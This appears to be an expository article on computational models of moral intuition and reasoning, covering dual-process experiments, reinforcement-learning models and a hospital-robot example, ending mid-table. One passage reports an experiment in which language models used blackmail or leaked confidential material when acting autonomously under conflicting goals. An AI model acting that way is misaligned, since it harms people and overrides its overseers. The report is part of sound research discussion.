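# Computational models of moral reasoning and moral intuition in artificial agents, and how they are tested

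## Moral intuition, moral reasoning and what it means to model them

Computational models of moral judgment are programs that take in a situation and return a verdict or an action that people would assess in moral terms. Psychologists build them to explain how people judge, and engineers build them so that robots and software agents behave acceptably in situations nobody planned for. Much of this work draws on the idea from psychology that people make some moral judgments immediately and others by thinking them through. Psychologists disagree considerably about this idea, and their disagreements carry over into the modeling work.

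A moral intuition is a moral judgment that arises quickly, without the agent working through reasons for it. Moral reasoning is the process of reaching or revising a moral judgment step by step, using reasons, rules or predicted consequences. Psychologists usually include consciousness in the definitions. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes an intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly, with a sense of good or bad attached, without the person being aware of having weighed evidence. Reasoning takes effort, and the person knows it is happening. Nobody can inspect a robot's awareness, so definitions that also cover machines must rest on what an observer can measure.

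Speed is the easiest thing to measure. A related measure is how judgments change under a deadline or mental load, meaning a second task such as holding a string of digits in memory. On Haidt's account, reasoning draws on limited attention and intuition does not, so load should slow or change reasoned judgments but not intuitive ones. An experimenter can do something similar to a program by reducing the number of steps it may compute before it answers.

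It is harder to establish whether the reasons a person offers had any part in producing the judgment. Here, a reason drove a judgment if the judgment would have been different without it. Haidt's article begins with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of birth control, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them immediately and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many admit that they cannot explain their verdict but keep it anyway, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, examined the harm-based reasons people give for such verdicts and found that few participants stated, endorsed and applied them consistently.

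### Kohlberg, Haidt and Greene

Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist who did most to set the field's agenda from the 1960s, gave people moral dilemmas and studied how they argued. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop for a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages of increasing sophistication and held that children move through them as they become able to see a situation from other people's side. He thought that people could take feelings into account but made moral decisions by reasoning, by which he meant conscious thought in ordinary moral language. This position is called rationalism.

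Haidt's social intuitionist model reverses the order of reasoning and judgment. A quick intuition causes the judgment, and reasoning comes afterwards, mostly to defend the judgment to other people. The model allows that people sometimes reason their way past a weak intuition, and that imagining oneself in another's place can trigger a second intuition that competes with the first. Haidt cited interviews in the United States and Brazil about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog, in which people's discomfort predicted condemnation better than their claims about harm did. Haidt also reasonably objected to Kohlberg's method, because an interviewer who challenges every answer will elicit a lot of reasoning whether or not people reason when left alone. But this evidence comes mainly from taboo violations, and Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not as established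 fact.

Joshua Greene kept both processes and linked each mainly to one kind of moral judgment. As Guglielmo (2015) recounts in *Moral judgment as information processing*, two imaginary cases inspired the theory. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept the first act and reject the second, although the numbers are the same. Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off an automatic emotional response, while the thought of flipping a switch does not, so people decide the switch case by counting lives more calmly. Dual-process theory in general holds only that a fast, automatic process and a slow, controlled one both produce judgments and can conflict.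 Greene's version adds that the fast process mainly supports deontological judgments, which respect duties and rights whatever the result, and the slow one supports utilitarian judgments, which aim at the greatest overall good. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the two processes to a camera's automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and its manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient.

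### What the experiments found

If Greene is right, utilitarian answers to cases like the footbridge should take longer, and deadlines or mental load should make them rarer.

Some results fit the view that utilitarian judgments depend on deliberate reasoning. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014) lists findings that people who do well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer give more utilitarian responses, that cognitive load reduces those responses in several studies, and that sleep-deprived people take longer to reach them. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment* (2021), participants took an average of 6.6 seconds to approve of doing harm in a dilemma and 2.9 seconds to refuse.

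The contrary evidence is at least as strong. Greene's own experiment on cognitive load, with 82 people, slowed utilitarian answers by 0.75 seconds but did not change which answers people gave. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States on four trolley-type dilemmas, some under a deadline and some under load, and neither treatment changed the answers. Many earlier studies were far smaller. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), people decided faster when dilemmas set the two principles against each other, whereas Greene's account predicts slower decisions. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) describes the effect of load as still debated. The 2014 paper counts a working-memory study by Moore and colleagues as support for Greene, but Tinghög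 and colleagues report that it found no general effect.

Response times are also hard to interpret because people take longer to choose when they feel torn, whichever option they pick, and people who give an unpopular answer to a dilemma tend to have been torn. Jonathan Baron and colleagues found that deontological answers were faster in cases like the footbridge, where most people give them, but found no difference in dilemmas that split people evenly. Baron and Burcu Gürçay then pooled 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which kind of judgment a person would make. A gap like the one between 6.6 and 2.9 seconds may therefore reflect how unusual it is to approve of the harm, rather than a slow process overruling a fast one.

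Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticize inferring how people reason from the answers they give. To label everyone who would divert the trolley a utilitarian reasoner, a researcher must assume that people use only the two kinds of reasoning being considered, that each kind always recommends the same act, and that nobody makes a mistake in applying them. If half the participants divert the trolley, that half may have reasoned about consequences, or the whole group may have answered at random. Quinlan and Cohen make a similar point about Greene's first brain-scanning study, of 2001. Regions that researchers then associated with emotion were more active during footbridge-type dilemmas than during switch-type ones, but this comparison between scenarios gave no evidence that people who said yes used different regions from people who said no.

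Their criticism of the labelling seems right, but they go too far in calling the theory unfalsifiable. Its prediction about time pressure and cognitive load could fail, and Tinghög and colleagues found that it did. A modest version of dual-process theory still holds, in which people sometimes judge at once and sometimes after thought, and the two judgements can disagree. There is much weaker support for matching each process to a school of ethics.

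### Keeping process apart from content

Guglielmo distinguishes the question of what information a judgment uses from the question of what process turns that information into a verdict. Researchers in this field often conflate the two, but answering one does not answer the other. Three common equations do not account for this difference.

Intuition differs from both emotion and rule-following. Haidt gave feeling a large role, but he classed intuition, reasoning and the appraisals inside emotions as forms of cognition, and distinguished intuition from reasoning by speed, effort and conscious access to the process. A fast moral component therefore need not simulate anger or disgust. People can also follow rules through deliberate reasoning, as a doctor does when working out step by step whether a confidentiality rule covers a case and whether an exception applies. Greene describes the manual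 mode in his camera analogy as "conscious, explicit, rule-based reasoning".

The third equation, between reasoning and cost-benefit calculation, has had the most direct test. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, ran three experiments in which some participants thought about reasons that would justify their answers and others went with their gut. Everyone judged 48 dilemmas, made from 12 stories in four versions each. The versions varied whether the benefits of acting outweighed the costs, and whether a moral norm forbade the act or called for it. From the pattern of answers the researchers estimated three quantities. With probability *C* a person's answer follows the consequences; if it does not, then with probability *N* it follows the norm; if neither governs the answer, then with probability *I* the person favours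 doing nothing. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, as in the footbridge case, the chance that a person approves of it is therefore

*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Across the 917 participants, thinking about reasons raised *N* from 0.56 to 0.61, while *C* stayed at 0.26 and *I* at 0.54. With these values, the formula predicts an approval rate of 0.41 without reasons and 0.39 with them, which matches participants' answers. The researchers found no significant difference when they counted approvals of such acts, so a study that used only that count would probably have missed the effect.

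The third experiment added a group who took a moment to think about their intuitions. They scored no higher on *N* than the people who went with their gut, and the groups spent about the same time on the task, so the content of the thinking seems to have mattered more than the amount. Ng and colleagues note that the people who thought about reasons also expected to explain themselves afterwards, and so may have drifted towards answers that others approve of. They did not measure what participants were thinking, and the effect shrank when they left out five questionable stories. Quinlan and Cohen object that the three-part model also fixes in advance which answer counts as following consequences or norms. Their objection bears more on what *N* means than on the finding that telling people to consider reasons shifted their answers, in the opposite direction from what we would expect if reasoning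 were cost-benefit calculation. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) found more generally that greater reflection goes with greater sensitivity to both consequences and norms.

### A robot outside a patient's door

A single example will help compare the artificial agents. A hospital delivery robot has learned never to enter a patient's room uninvited. One night it passes a closed door and hears a thud and a cry, and it can either enter or carry on.

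Carrying on could be the robot's intuitive response and entering its reasoned one, or the reverse, depending on how it is designed. In the first design, past penalties for entering rooms would give the act a low value that the robot looks up without predicting anything (model-free learning), while a slower process would predict that a patient may be lying hurt on the floor (model-based learning). The opposite design is just as easy to build. The robot might have a fast response to cries that sends it straight through the door, and a slow process that works out that the patient is in isolation and that an unsterilised machine could do serious harm. Somebody who saw only the robot's choice could not tell which design it had. The choice also depends on whether the patient's distress affects the decision, which is the subject of models of empathy.

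### Three things a designer may want

When a robot's makers say it has good moral judgment, they may mean that it judges as people do, that it follows a stated specification, or that it judges correctly. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and one can be true of the robot while the others are false.

To show that the robot judges as people do, its makers would put the case to nurses, patients or the public and compare the answers. Matching answers may be enough for an engineer, but a psychologist who uses the robot as a theory of the mind will want further similarities, such as slow decisions where people are slow and mistakes where people make them. Neither comparison shows that the shared answer is right. Haidt's review describes people who assume that good-looking people have good character and who blame innocent victims for their suffering. A robot that copied people faithfully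 would copy these biases too, and might help attractive patients sooner.

A specification avoids some of that. But under the rule "never enter a patient's room uninvited", the robot that rolls past the cry has complied fully, though most people would presumably want it to go in, and a patient may die. The makers could add "except in an emergency", but that helps only as far as the robot can recognise an emergency, and it doesn't settle how much evidence of one should outweigh a patient's privacy. A specification can also be unjust from the start, in which case better compliance makes things worse.

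Correctness is the most ambitious aim and the hardest to test, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about the footbridge case, and a designer who claims that the robot is right to enter has to defend that claim with moral argument, which survey results can inform but not settle. If people are biased, a robot that judged correctly would disagree with them and score worse on a comparison with human answers.

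Designers do confuse these aims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Training on these judgments is a reasonable way to predict what such people will say, but critics objected when the developers presented Delphi as a future source of moral judgment, because the data could support only the claim about prediction. Whichever aim a designer picks, a model that judges well may still act badly. Van Duijn and colleagues also report an experiment in which language models that did well on ordinary safety and judgment tests sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material once they could send emails on their own and faced conflicting goals. Likewise, the delivery robot could say, when asked, that it ought to help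 a patient who cries out, but drive past the patient's door when this happens.

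## Learned action values and predicted outcomes as models of intuition and reasoning

In 2013, Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately proposed that moral intuition and moral reasoning resemble two existing methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards and penalties to improve its choices. In model-free learning, the agent learns an action's value directly from the rewards and penalties that followed it, without predicting what the action will cause. In model-based learning, the agent learns what actions cause and values each action by its predicted outcomes. On this proposal, a person who recoils from pushing somebody is using a model-free value, and a person who counts the lives at stake is using a model-based one.

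Cushman distinguishes two processes by what they assign value to: the model-free process values actions, and the model-based process values outcomes. Both also handle information, so he does not treat one as emotion and the other as reason. That older contrast fits moral judgment poorly, because someone who wants to save five lives has to care about them as well as count them, and someone who recoils from a push must first recognise it as a push. The equations for the two processes are also explicit enough for a programmer to build the agent and observe its behaviour.

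### Working out what the robot should do

A model-free learner stores a value *Q*(*a*) for each action *a*. Whenever it takes the action and receives a reward or penalty *r*, it updates the value:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + *α*(*r* − *Q*(*a*))

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the action's outcome and the outcome the agent expected from its stored value. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this gap the update closes. If *α* is 1, only the latest outcome counts. If *α* is small, the value moves gradually towards a long-run average. In both cases the agent stores a single number and doesn't keep a record of individual outcomes.

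Suppose that, for the hospital robot outside the patient's door, carrying on has a value of 0 and entering also started at 0. The robot has since entered rooms uninvited twice and received a penalty of −1 each time. With *α* at 0.5, the first penalty lowers the value of entering to −0.5 and the second to −0.75, so the robot would carry on if it chose by these values alone.

A model-based learner multiplies the value *V*(*o*) of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and adds up the results:

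model-based value of *a* = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *V*(*o*)

Suppose the thud and the cry give a 0.6 chance that the patient has fallen, and finding a fallen patient is worth +10. There is a 0.4 chance that nothing is wrong, in which case entering is an intrusion worth −2. The predicted value of entering is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2, so this process favours entering.

Many models combine the two values with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

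*w* · (model-based value) + (1 − *w*) · (model-free value)

The robot enters if 5.2*w* − 0.75(1 − *w*) > 0, which is true when *w* exceeds about 0.13. A fixed weight like this is the simplest form of arbitration, the mechanism that determines which process, or what mixture of processes, controls the decision. Models of human choice usually add some randomness, so the option with the higher total is more likely, but not certain, to be chosen.

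Further penalties would barely change the robot's decision. Repeated penalties of −1 can't push the learned value below −1, and even at that value the robot would need a *w* of only about 0.16. The evidence of a fall matters much more. If the probability of a fall dropped from 0.6 to 0.2, the predicted value of entering would shrink to 0.4, and *w* would need to exceed about 0.65.

The calculation also depends on which situations the designer treats as the same, and the learning rule does not determine which grouping is right. Model-free learners normally store a value for each action in each situation, so swinging a hammer at a nail can be good and swinging it at a shin bad. If the robot treats the present case as "closed door", the old penalties apply. If it has a separate entry for "closed door with a cry behind it", the learned value is 0 because it has never received a penalty there,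 and the conflict disappears.

The two kinds of learner behave most differently when circumstances change. In a standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then feed it until it wants no more. Under some conditions, the rat still goes back to the lever and keeps pressing. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, describes a similar case in which someone going down to the cellar to replace a dead bulb flips the light switch on the way. Flipping the switch still has a high learned value because it turned the light on so many times before, even though the person knows it won't now.

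### How the proposal explains moral judgments

Cushman used the same idea to explain why people accept diverting the trolley in the switch case but refuse to push the man in the footbridge case. Shoving people usually gets someone hurt or in trouble, so the act acquires a low model-free value. That value does not reflect the five workers whom this push would save. Flipping a switch has no such history. A model-based process that rates one death as better than five favors acting in both cases, so the two processes conflict only in the footbridge case.

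Few people have learned from experience not to push someone off a bridge. Cushman argues that model-free values can also come from watching others and from instruction. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds that a model-based process might simulate an action's results and use them to train the model-free value. An agent could then learn to avoid a violent act it had never tried.

Some of the better evidence that actions carry values of their own comes from experiments with pretend violence. Cushman and colleagues had people hit an experimenter's trouser leg with a hammer, knowing that a plastic pipe was inside, and fire a heavy replica gun at the experimenter's face. Nobody expected any harm, but performing these acts produced a bodily stress response, and a stronger one than watching someone else perform them. If people had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have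 produced a similar response. The difference supports the idea that people attach values to actions themselves, but it does not establish that they acquire those values through model-free learning.

Crockett was more cautious, and wrote that the match between learning systems and schools of ethics holds only "on the surface". Judgments that look deontological probably come from several systems working together, including one that Crockett calls Pavlovian. This system produces reflexes of approach and withdrawal, and tends to make a person hold still at the prospect of something terrible. In Crockett's account, the three systems each assign values to actions, like experts casting votes, and the decision depends on the sum of those values.

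Pavlovian reflexes could also explain why people object more to harm that serves as a means than to harm that is a side effect. In one version of the footbridge case, a switch opens a trapdoor under the large man. Nobody pushes him, but people still judge this more harshly than diverting the trolley onto a track where he happens to be standing. Crockett suggests that people thinking through a plan stop following any branch that reaches something awful, and so give less weight to everything on that branch.

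Suppose saving five is worth +5, one death −1, and the cut halves the weight of a branch. When the trolley is diverted, the death lies on its own branch, and the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only because the man dies, so both outcomes lie on the same branch and the total is 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. The same deaths and rescues give different values because the plans are structured differently. Cushman instead attributes the difference to learning. To use a death as a means, the agent must adopt the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually turned out badly.

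Crockett also cites physiological evidence. Patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine the two kinds of value, are less likely to reject pushing, and a drug that enhances serotonin makes people reject such harms more often. Stress shifts control from model-based to model-free processes in other tasks, and one study found that it also changes moral decisions in the expected direction. These findings fit the proposal, but most fit the older contrast between emotion and deliberate control about equally well.

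### Telling the two kinds of learning apart

Avoiding harm does not by itself show which kind of learning an agent has used. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, describes a 1964 experiment in which monkeys pulled a chain for food. When the experimenters wired the chain to shock another monkey, several monkeys stopped pulling and went without the food. They may have learned a bad value for pulling from the shrieks that followed it, or they may have expected the next pull to hurt their neighbour, and both explanations predict the same behaviour.

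Psychologists separate the use of learned action values from the use of predicted outcomes with the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A player chooses between A and B. A usually leads to a red room and B to a blue one, but occasionally each leads to the other room. The player then receives a good or bad result, and the chance of a good result in each room drifts over time.

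Trials on which a choice leads to an unlikely room distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose the player chooses A, lands unexpectedly in the blue room and wins a prize. A model-free learner raises the value of A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue room and switches to B, which is more likely to lead there. Researchers therefore measure how often people repeat their previous choice. People show model-free learning if they repeat it more after good results, whatever the route, and model-based learning if the effect of the result depends on whether the route was common or rare.

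In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) gave 36 people a version of the task with painful electric shocks. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others, and the experimenters delivered a tenth of them at the end. People used both model-free and model-based learning. The estimated weight on model-based values was 0.55 when they were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger, mainly because they were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger. Simulated agents that used only model-free learning received about as many shocks as those that used only model-based learning.

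The same participants also answered questions about morality. Those who more strongly rejected harming an innocent person for the greater good tended to be more model-free when learning on the stranger's behalf (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman's proposal predicts. But participants whose moral judgments depended more on how much a victim suffered also showed more signs of model-free learning, whereas the proposal links concern for outcomes to model-based learning. Lockwood and colleagues had anticipated this possibility, because a model-free learner reacts to recent outcomes even though it does not predict future ones. These were exploratory analyses of 36 people, so both results are weak evidence.

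In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) asked whether people who reason more, or better, give more utilitarian answers. Across eight studies of 4,204 people, they measured reasoning through questionnaires, behavioural tasks and brain anatomy. They also used a two-step task in which bad outcomes hurt another person. A person may approve of pushing the man after carefully weighing the lives or simply because harming him seems less terrible, so several of the studies used a method that scores these two tendencies separately. Taken together, the measures of reasoning were associated with a preference for saving more lives but not with concern about causing harm.

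That is good evidence that people who reason more also tend to be utilitarians. It is compatible with Tinghög and colleagues' experiments, in which deadlines and mental load did not change people's answers, since a person who has often reasoned about such trade-offs may no longer need to. But a link between reasoning in general and utilitarian answers does not show that model-based learning produces those answers, or that model-free learning produces the refusals.

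### A two-step task with a moral choice in it

In the earlier versions, people chose between abstract symbols, and only the outcomes mattered morally. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) put a dilemma at the first step. Each of 130 participants imagined working for a railroad company and decided 125 times where to send a wagon full of explosives and pathogens as it approached a junction.

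The left track leads to a reservoir. If the wagon explodes there, about 100 people catch a disease that kills roughly 2% of them. The right track is closed, and a colleague working on it will probably die if the wagon comes. Sending the wagon left obeys the closure sign and the rule against killing, while sending it right puts about one fewer life at risk. In a pilot study, two-thirds to three-quarters of participants understood the options this way. In the main experiment, people chose the closed track 56% of the time.

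A computer then sent the wagon down the track the participant had chosen on 70% of trials. On the other 30%, it sent the wagon down the other track and showed an error symbol on the screen. Either track could turn out well, because the wagon might stay intact or the colleague might escape. The probability of a good outcome on each track started at 0.5 and drifted between 0.25 and 0.75.

Suppose a participant sends the wagon down the closed track, an error takes it to the reservoir, and nobody is hurt. Let all values start at 0, let a good outcome count as +1, and let *α* be 0.5. The model-free value of choosing the closed track rises to 0.5, although the wagon never went there. In the model-based calculation, the value of the reservoir itself rises to 0.5, so choosing the reservoir is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and choosing the closed track 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The model-free values therefore favor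 repeating the choice, while the model-based values favor switching to the reservoir.

| Previous trial | Purely model-free learner | Purely model-based learner | Participants who repeated their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order carried out, good outcome | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat | 90.2% |
| Order carried out, bad outcome | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat | 87.0% |
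| Computer error, good outcome | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat | 88.6% |
| Computer error, bad outcome | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat | 88.7% |

Both effects were statistically significant but small. People repeated their choices more after good outcomes overall (odds ratio 1.08, where 1 means no effect), which Tahmasebi and colleagues had specified in advance as the sign of model-free learning. The outcome also had a larger effect when the computer had obeyed (odds ratio 1.09), the sign of model-based learning. Participants stayed with the same track almost nine times in ten whatever the outcome, and even when the computer obeyed, a good outcome raised that rate by only about three percentage points.

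After a computer error, the outcome made no detectable difference. The two kinds of learning may have cancelled out, since they pull in opposite directions on those trials. But participants would produce much the same pattern if they disregarded outcomes that the computer had caused by mistake, which would be natural in a moral task because they did not order what happened. Lockwood and colleagues similarly warn that apparently model-free behaviour in the two-step task can come from a person using a different model of the task.

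Tahmasebi and colleagues also fitted the weighted mixture to each participant's choices. The average weight on model-based values was 45%. The weight was below one half for 57% of participants, below one quarter for 26% and above three quarters for 10%. The method recovered known weights well in simulations. But the analysis began by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it would return an estimate near one half for a participant whose choices gave little information about the weight, such as someone who nearly always repeated the same choice. The model also had no separate term for a tendency to repeat choices regardless of their results, unlike the one Lockwood and colleagues fitted. The average is therefore weak evidence that people typically mix the two kinds of value in nearly equal parts.

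The experiment tests how people learn which of two moral options to rely on, not whether rule-following is model-free and cost-benefit thinking model-based. In the fitted model, choosing the rule and choosing the greater good each have both a model-free and a model-based value, and a colleague's death and an outbreak both count as −1. Tahmasebi and colleagues interpret the results as learning about decision strategies, but they acknowledge that participants may only have learned which track to pick. They found no link between a participant's fitted weight and scores for cognitive reflection, empathy or moral outlook, though the study was too small to test this well.

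### Objections to the mapping

Some objections concern how well model-free learning explains even the moral judgments it seems to fit best. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, points out that people learn to dislike many actions that they don't consider wrong. Someone bitten by a dog may dread stroking one without thinking it immoral, so a moral judgment must require something besides a low learned value. Ayars also found little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments when everything else is equal. This prediction would be easy to test in an artificial agent by giving two copies different histories, but the result wouldn't show whether it holds for people.

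Railton goes further and denies that an intuition has to be simple. Native speakers sense at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, drawing on detailed knowledge of grammar that most of them could not put into words. Railton suggests that moral intuitions similarly arise from a rich, unconscious model of what actions cause, how people feel and what sort of person would act that way. If so, they would be fast and hard to explain but would still depend on predicted outcomes.

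Railton argues, in part, that the footbridge intuition lasts too long to be a habit. Somebody whose cellar light stays broken for weeks will eventually stop flipping the switch, but philosophers who have thought about trolleys for years still feel that pushing is worse. This argument is not very persuasive, because imagining a push provides no new outcomes to learn from, and real pushes still end badly, so a model-free value against pushing would keep being reinforced.

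Two cases that Railton put to students are harder to explain away. In Beckon, a large man stands across the tracks from you, unable to see the trolley. If you beckon, he will step forward and be killed, and his body will save five workers. In Wave, you can wave five workers off the track, but another worker will see you, step onto the track and die. The gestures are almost identical, and neither involves force. In recent classes, 58% of students said one should not beckon, and 87% said one should wave. These results closely match the same students' answers to the footbridge and switch cases, respectively.

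Railton also asked how students would feel about a friend who had done these things. Among the students, 79% would trust the friend less for beckoning and 13% for waving. Nobody would trust the friend more for beckoning, although 42% had said it was the right thing to do. The students seem to have judged what the act revealed about the person. They did not always object to physical force. In another case, 70% approved of shoving a large man into a suicide bomber to save five bus passengers.

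These were informal polls of about 30 to 45 students, who could see one another's answers during the polling, and Railton does not present them as experiments. The contrast between Beckon and Wave still counts against any theory that attaches the bad value to a bodily movement. Cushman's version can accommodate this contrast because it allows values to attach to abstract features such as the subgoal of harming a person, which beckoning involves and waving does not. But an agent can only recognise a friendly gesture as a way of killing someone if it has worked out that the man will step forward and that the trolley will hit him. The aversion may be model-free, but the agent would need a causal model to know when to apply it.

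The mapping also has trouble with rules, since people can apply them through deliberate reasoning. Cushman accepted this and suggested that the rule might gradually become a habit, or that consulting the rule might itself have acquired a high model-free value. Either may be true, but in both cases the person is reasoning and need not be predicting outcomes. Ng and colleagues found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms but no more sensitive to consequences, as one would expect if much moral reasoning works this way.

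Norms can also enter a model-based calculation directly. The −2 that the hospital robot assigns to an intrusion represents a patient's claim to privacy, and the designer does not have to base it on discomfort or lost sleep. A designer who considered privacy close to inviolable could set it to −50. The predicted value of entering would then fall from 5.2 to −14, and the robot would stay outside, although its calculation would still be entirely model-based.

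Reactions to outcomes, however, can be immediate. People don't deliberate before grabbing a child who is about to step into traffic. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys report four studies in which they collected more than one response to each dilemma, and conclude that people can choose the greater good without first correcting an intuitive refusal. This is compatible with model-based planning, which is slow only when there are many possible actions and long chains of consequences to search. A trolley problem has two options and one step. The robot's calculation at the door is just as short, and a modern processor would finish it long before the robot stopped moving.

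## How an agent settles whether to follow a rule or weigh consequences

The hospital robot's designer picked the weight *w* in its calculation. A robot with a fixed weight relies on its predictions to the same degree at every door, and it never learns whether the weight was a good one. Some researchers therefore model arbitration as a separate mechanism. Its inputs may include how well each strategy has worked before, how much time there is, how uncertain the agent is about the outcomes and how much is at stake. The mechanism uses these to estimate the value of each strategy, then either chooses one or gives each a weight. It could also have the robot call a nurse.

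The agent can follow a moral rule or use cost-benefit reasoning, which means predicting how each option would affect people and choosing the one with the best total. This distinction is separate from the one between model-free and model-based learning, since an agent can learn how well a strategy works in either way. Tahmasebi and colleagues found signs of both kinds of learning in their two-step task.

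### Learning which strategy to trust

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2023), in *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, proposed an agent that learns from experience how much weight to give rules and cost-benefit reasoning. They started from the observation that people's moral decisions are often robust, partly because people use both strategies. Deep neural networks, by comparison, fail in ways that are hard to predict.

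Tahmasebi and colleagues, a team that includes all three of them, later published explicit equations for this kind of learning. The model-free part uses the same update as the robot's learned action values, except that each value *Q* now belongs to a strategy and not to an action. The reward *R* is 1 if the decision turned out well and −1 if it turned out badly. Only the strategy that the agent has just used gets a new value. The agent then chooses its next strategy with a probability that depends on the gap between the two values:

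*P*(cost-benefit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*τ* · [*Q*(cost-benefit) − *Q*(rules)]))

A large *τ* makes the agent choose the better-rated strategy almost every time, and a *τ* near zero makes it choose almost at random.

Suppose *α* is 0.5, *τ* is 2 and both values start at 0, so the robot is equally likely to use either strategy. It obeys the rule about closed doors and drives past the cry, and a nurse later finds the patient injured. The value of following rules falls to −0.5, and the probability of cost-benefit reasoning next time rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The next day the robot is carrying an urgent drug and comes to a corridor closed for cleaning. It weighs the consequences and drives through, and the drug arrives in time. The value of cost-benefit reasoning rises to 0.5, and the probability of using it again rises to 0.88.

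The robot had never encountered a closed corridor before, so a learner that stored values only for actions would have had no relevant value to use. Learning about strategies is attractive mainly because the learning carries over to new situations, but this is also a danger. A robot that has done well by ignoring signs on doors and corridors will also be more likely to open confidential records. The designer could keep separate values for areas such as privacy and hygiene, but then the robot needs enough experience in each area, and someone has to decide where one area ends and the next begins.

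A strategy's record also contains information that a single prediction lacks. Cost-benefit reasoning depends on accurate forecasts, so rules can produce better results where people often misjudge the effects of their actions. If a faulty microphone makes the robot keep mistaking television for cries of pain, cost-benefit reasoning will keep sending it into rooms where nobody needs help. The robot will learn to rely on the rule without having to diagnose the microphone.

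Past outcomes can also mislead an agent. Tahmasebi and colleagues imagine someone who honestly tells a friend that an outfit is out of style. Before the friend can answer, an unpleasant text message arrives and upsets them. When the person's spouse asks about the cooking the next day, a purely model-free learner will be less inclined to be honest, because honesty came just before a bad result, whereas a model-based learner can attribute the friend's bad mood to the message.

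Maier and colleagues tested their architecture's predictions in a large online experiment and found that it could capture how people learn to make moral decisions. They suggest that the same design could make AI systems safer, but their evidence comes from people. A robot that learns the way people do can still learn the wrong thing if it gets different feedback than they do.

### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

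The fullest evidence that people learn in this way comes from *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026). Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each made 13 choices in realistic dilemmas where a moral rule called for one option and cost-benefit reasoning for the other. They saw the outcome of each choice before moving on to the next dilemma.

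People moved towards whichever strategy had produced better consequences. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices and found that many participants had learned about the strategies in general, not about particular actions. The two-step task could not establish this because it repeated a single dilemma.

What participants had learned also carried over beyond the series of dilemmas. It affected the moral convictions they reported and a donation decision that was incentive-compatible, meaning that real money depended on their answer, so they had a reason to choose what they actually preferred. The donation result is particularly useful evidence because a participant who had only worked out how to do well in the experiment's imaginary world would have had no reason to give real money differently.

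Maier and colleagues conclude that individual differences in morality may be surprisingly malleable. Their experiments show that seeing the outcomes of a few decisions can change how people make later ones, which supports the idea of a learned arbitrator. The experiments do not show how long this change lasts against a lifetime of other experience. They also cannot show that the change was an improvement, except by the standard built into the outcomes people saw.

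### Rules and calculations as cheap substitutes for bargaining

An agent that learns from its record may have to make a serious decision before it has one. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, offers a theory of human moral thinking that explains why each strategy should work in some circumstances and not in others. Contractualism is the family of moral theories in which right conduct is whatever the people affected would agree to under suitable conditions. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and mental effort. According to this theory, everyone affected would ideally negotiate each case, but this is rarely practical, so people use shortcuts that come close to the same answer.

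The ideal bargain is commonly defined as the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have if talks failed, known in economics as the Nash bargaining solution. Levine and colleagues illustrate it with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person gets nothing and would never agree. An even split gives them $5 and $10. The total is $15, but the product, 50, is the highest possible.

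Shortcuts can simplify how people reach the agreement, what the agreement covers, or both:

| What the agreement covers | People actually negotiate | The agent imagines the negotiation | The agent reuses an earlier result |
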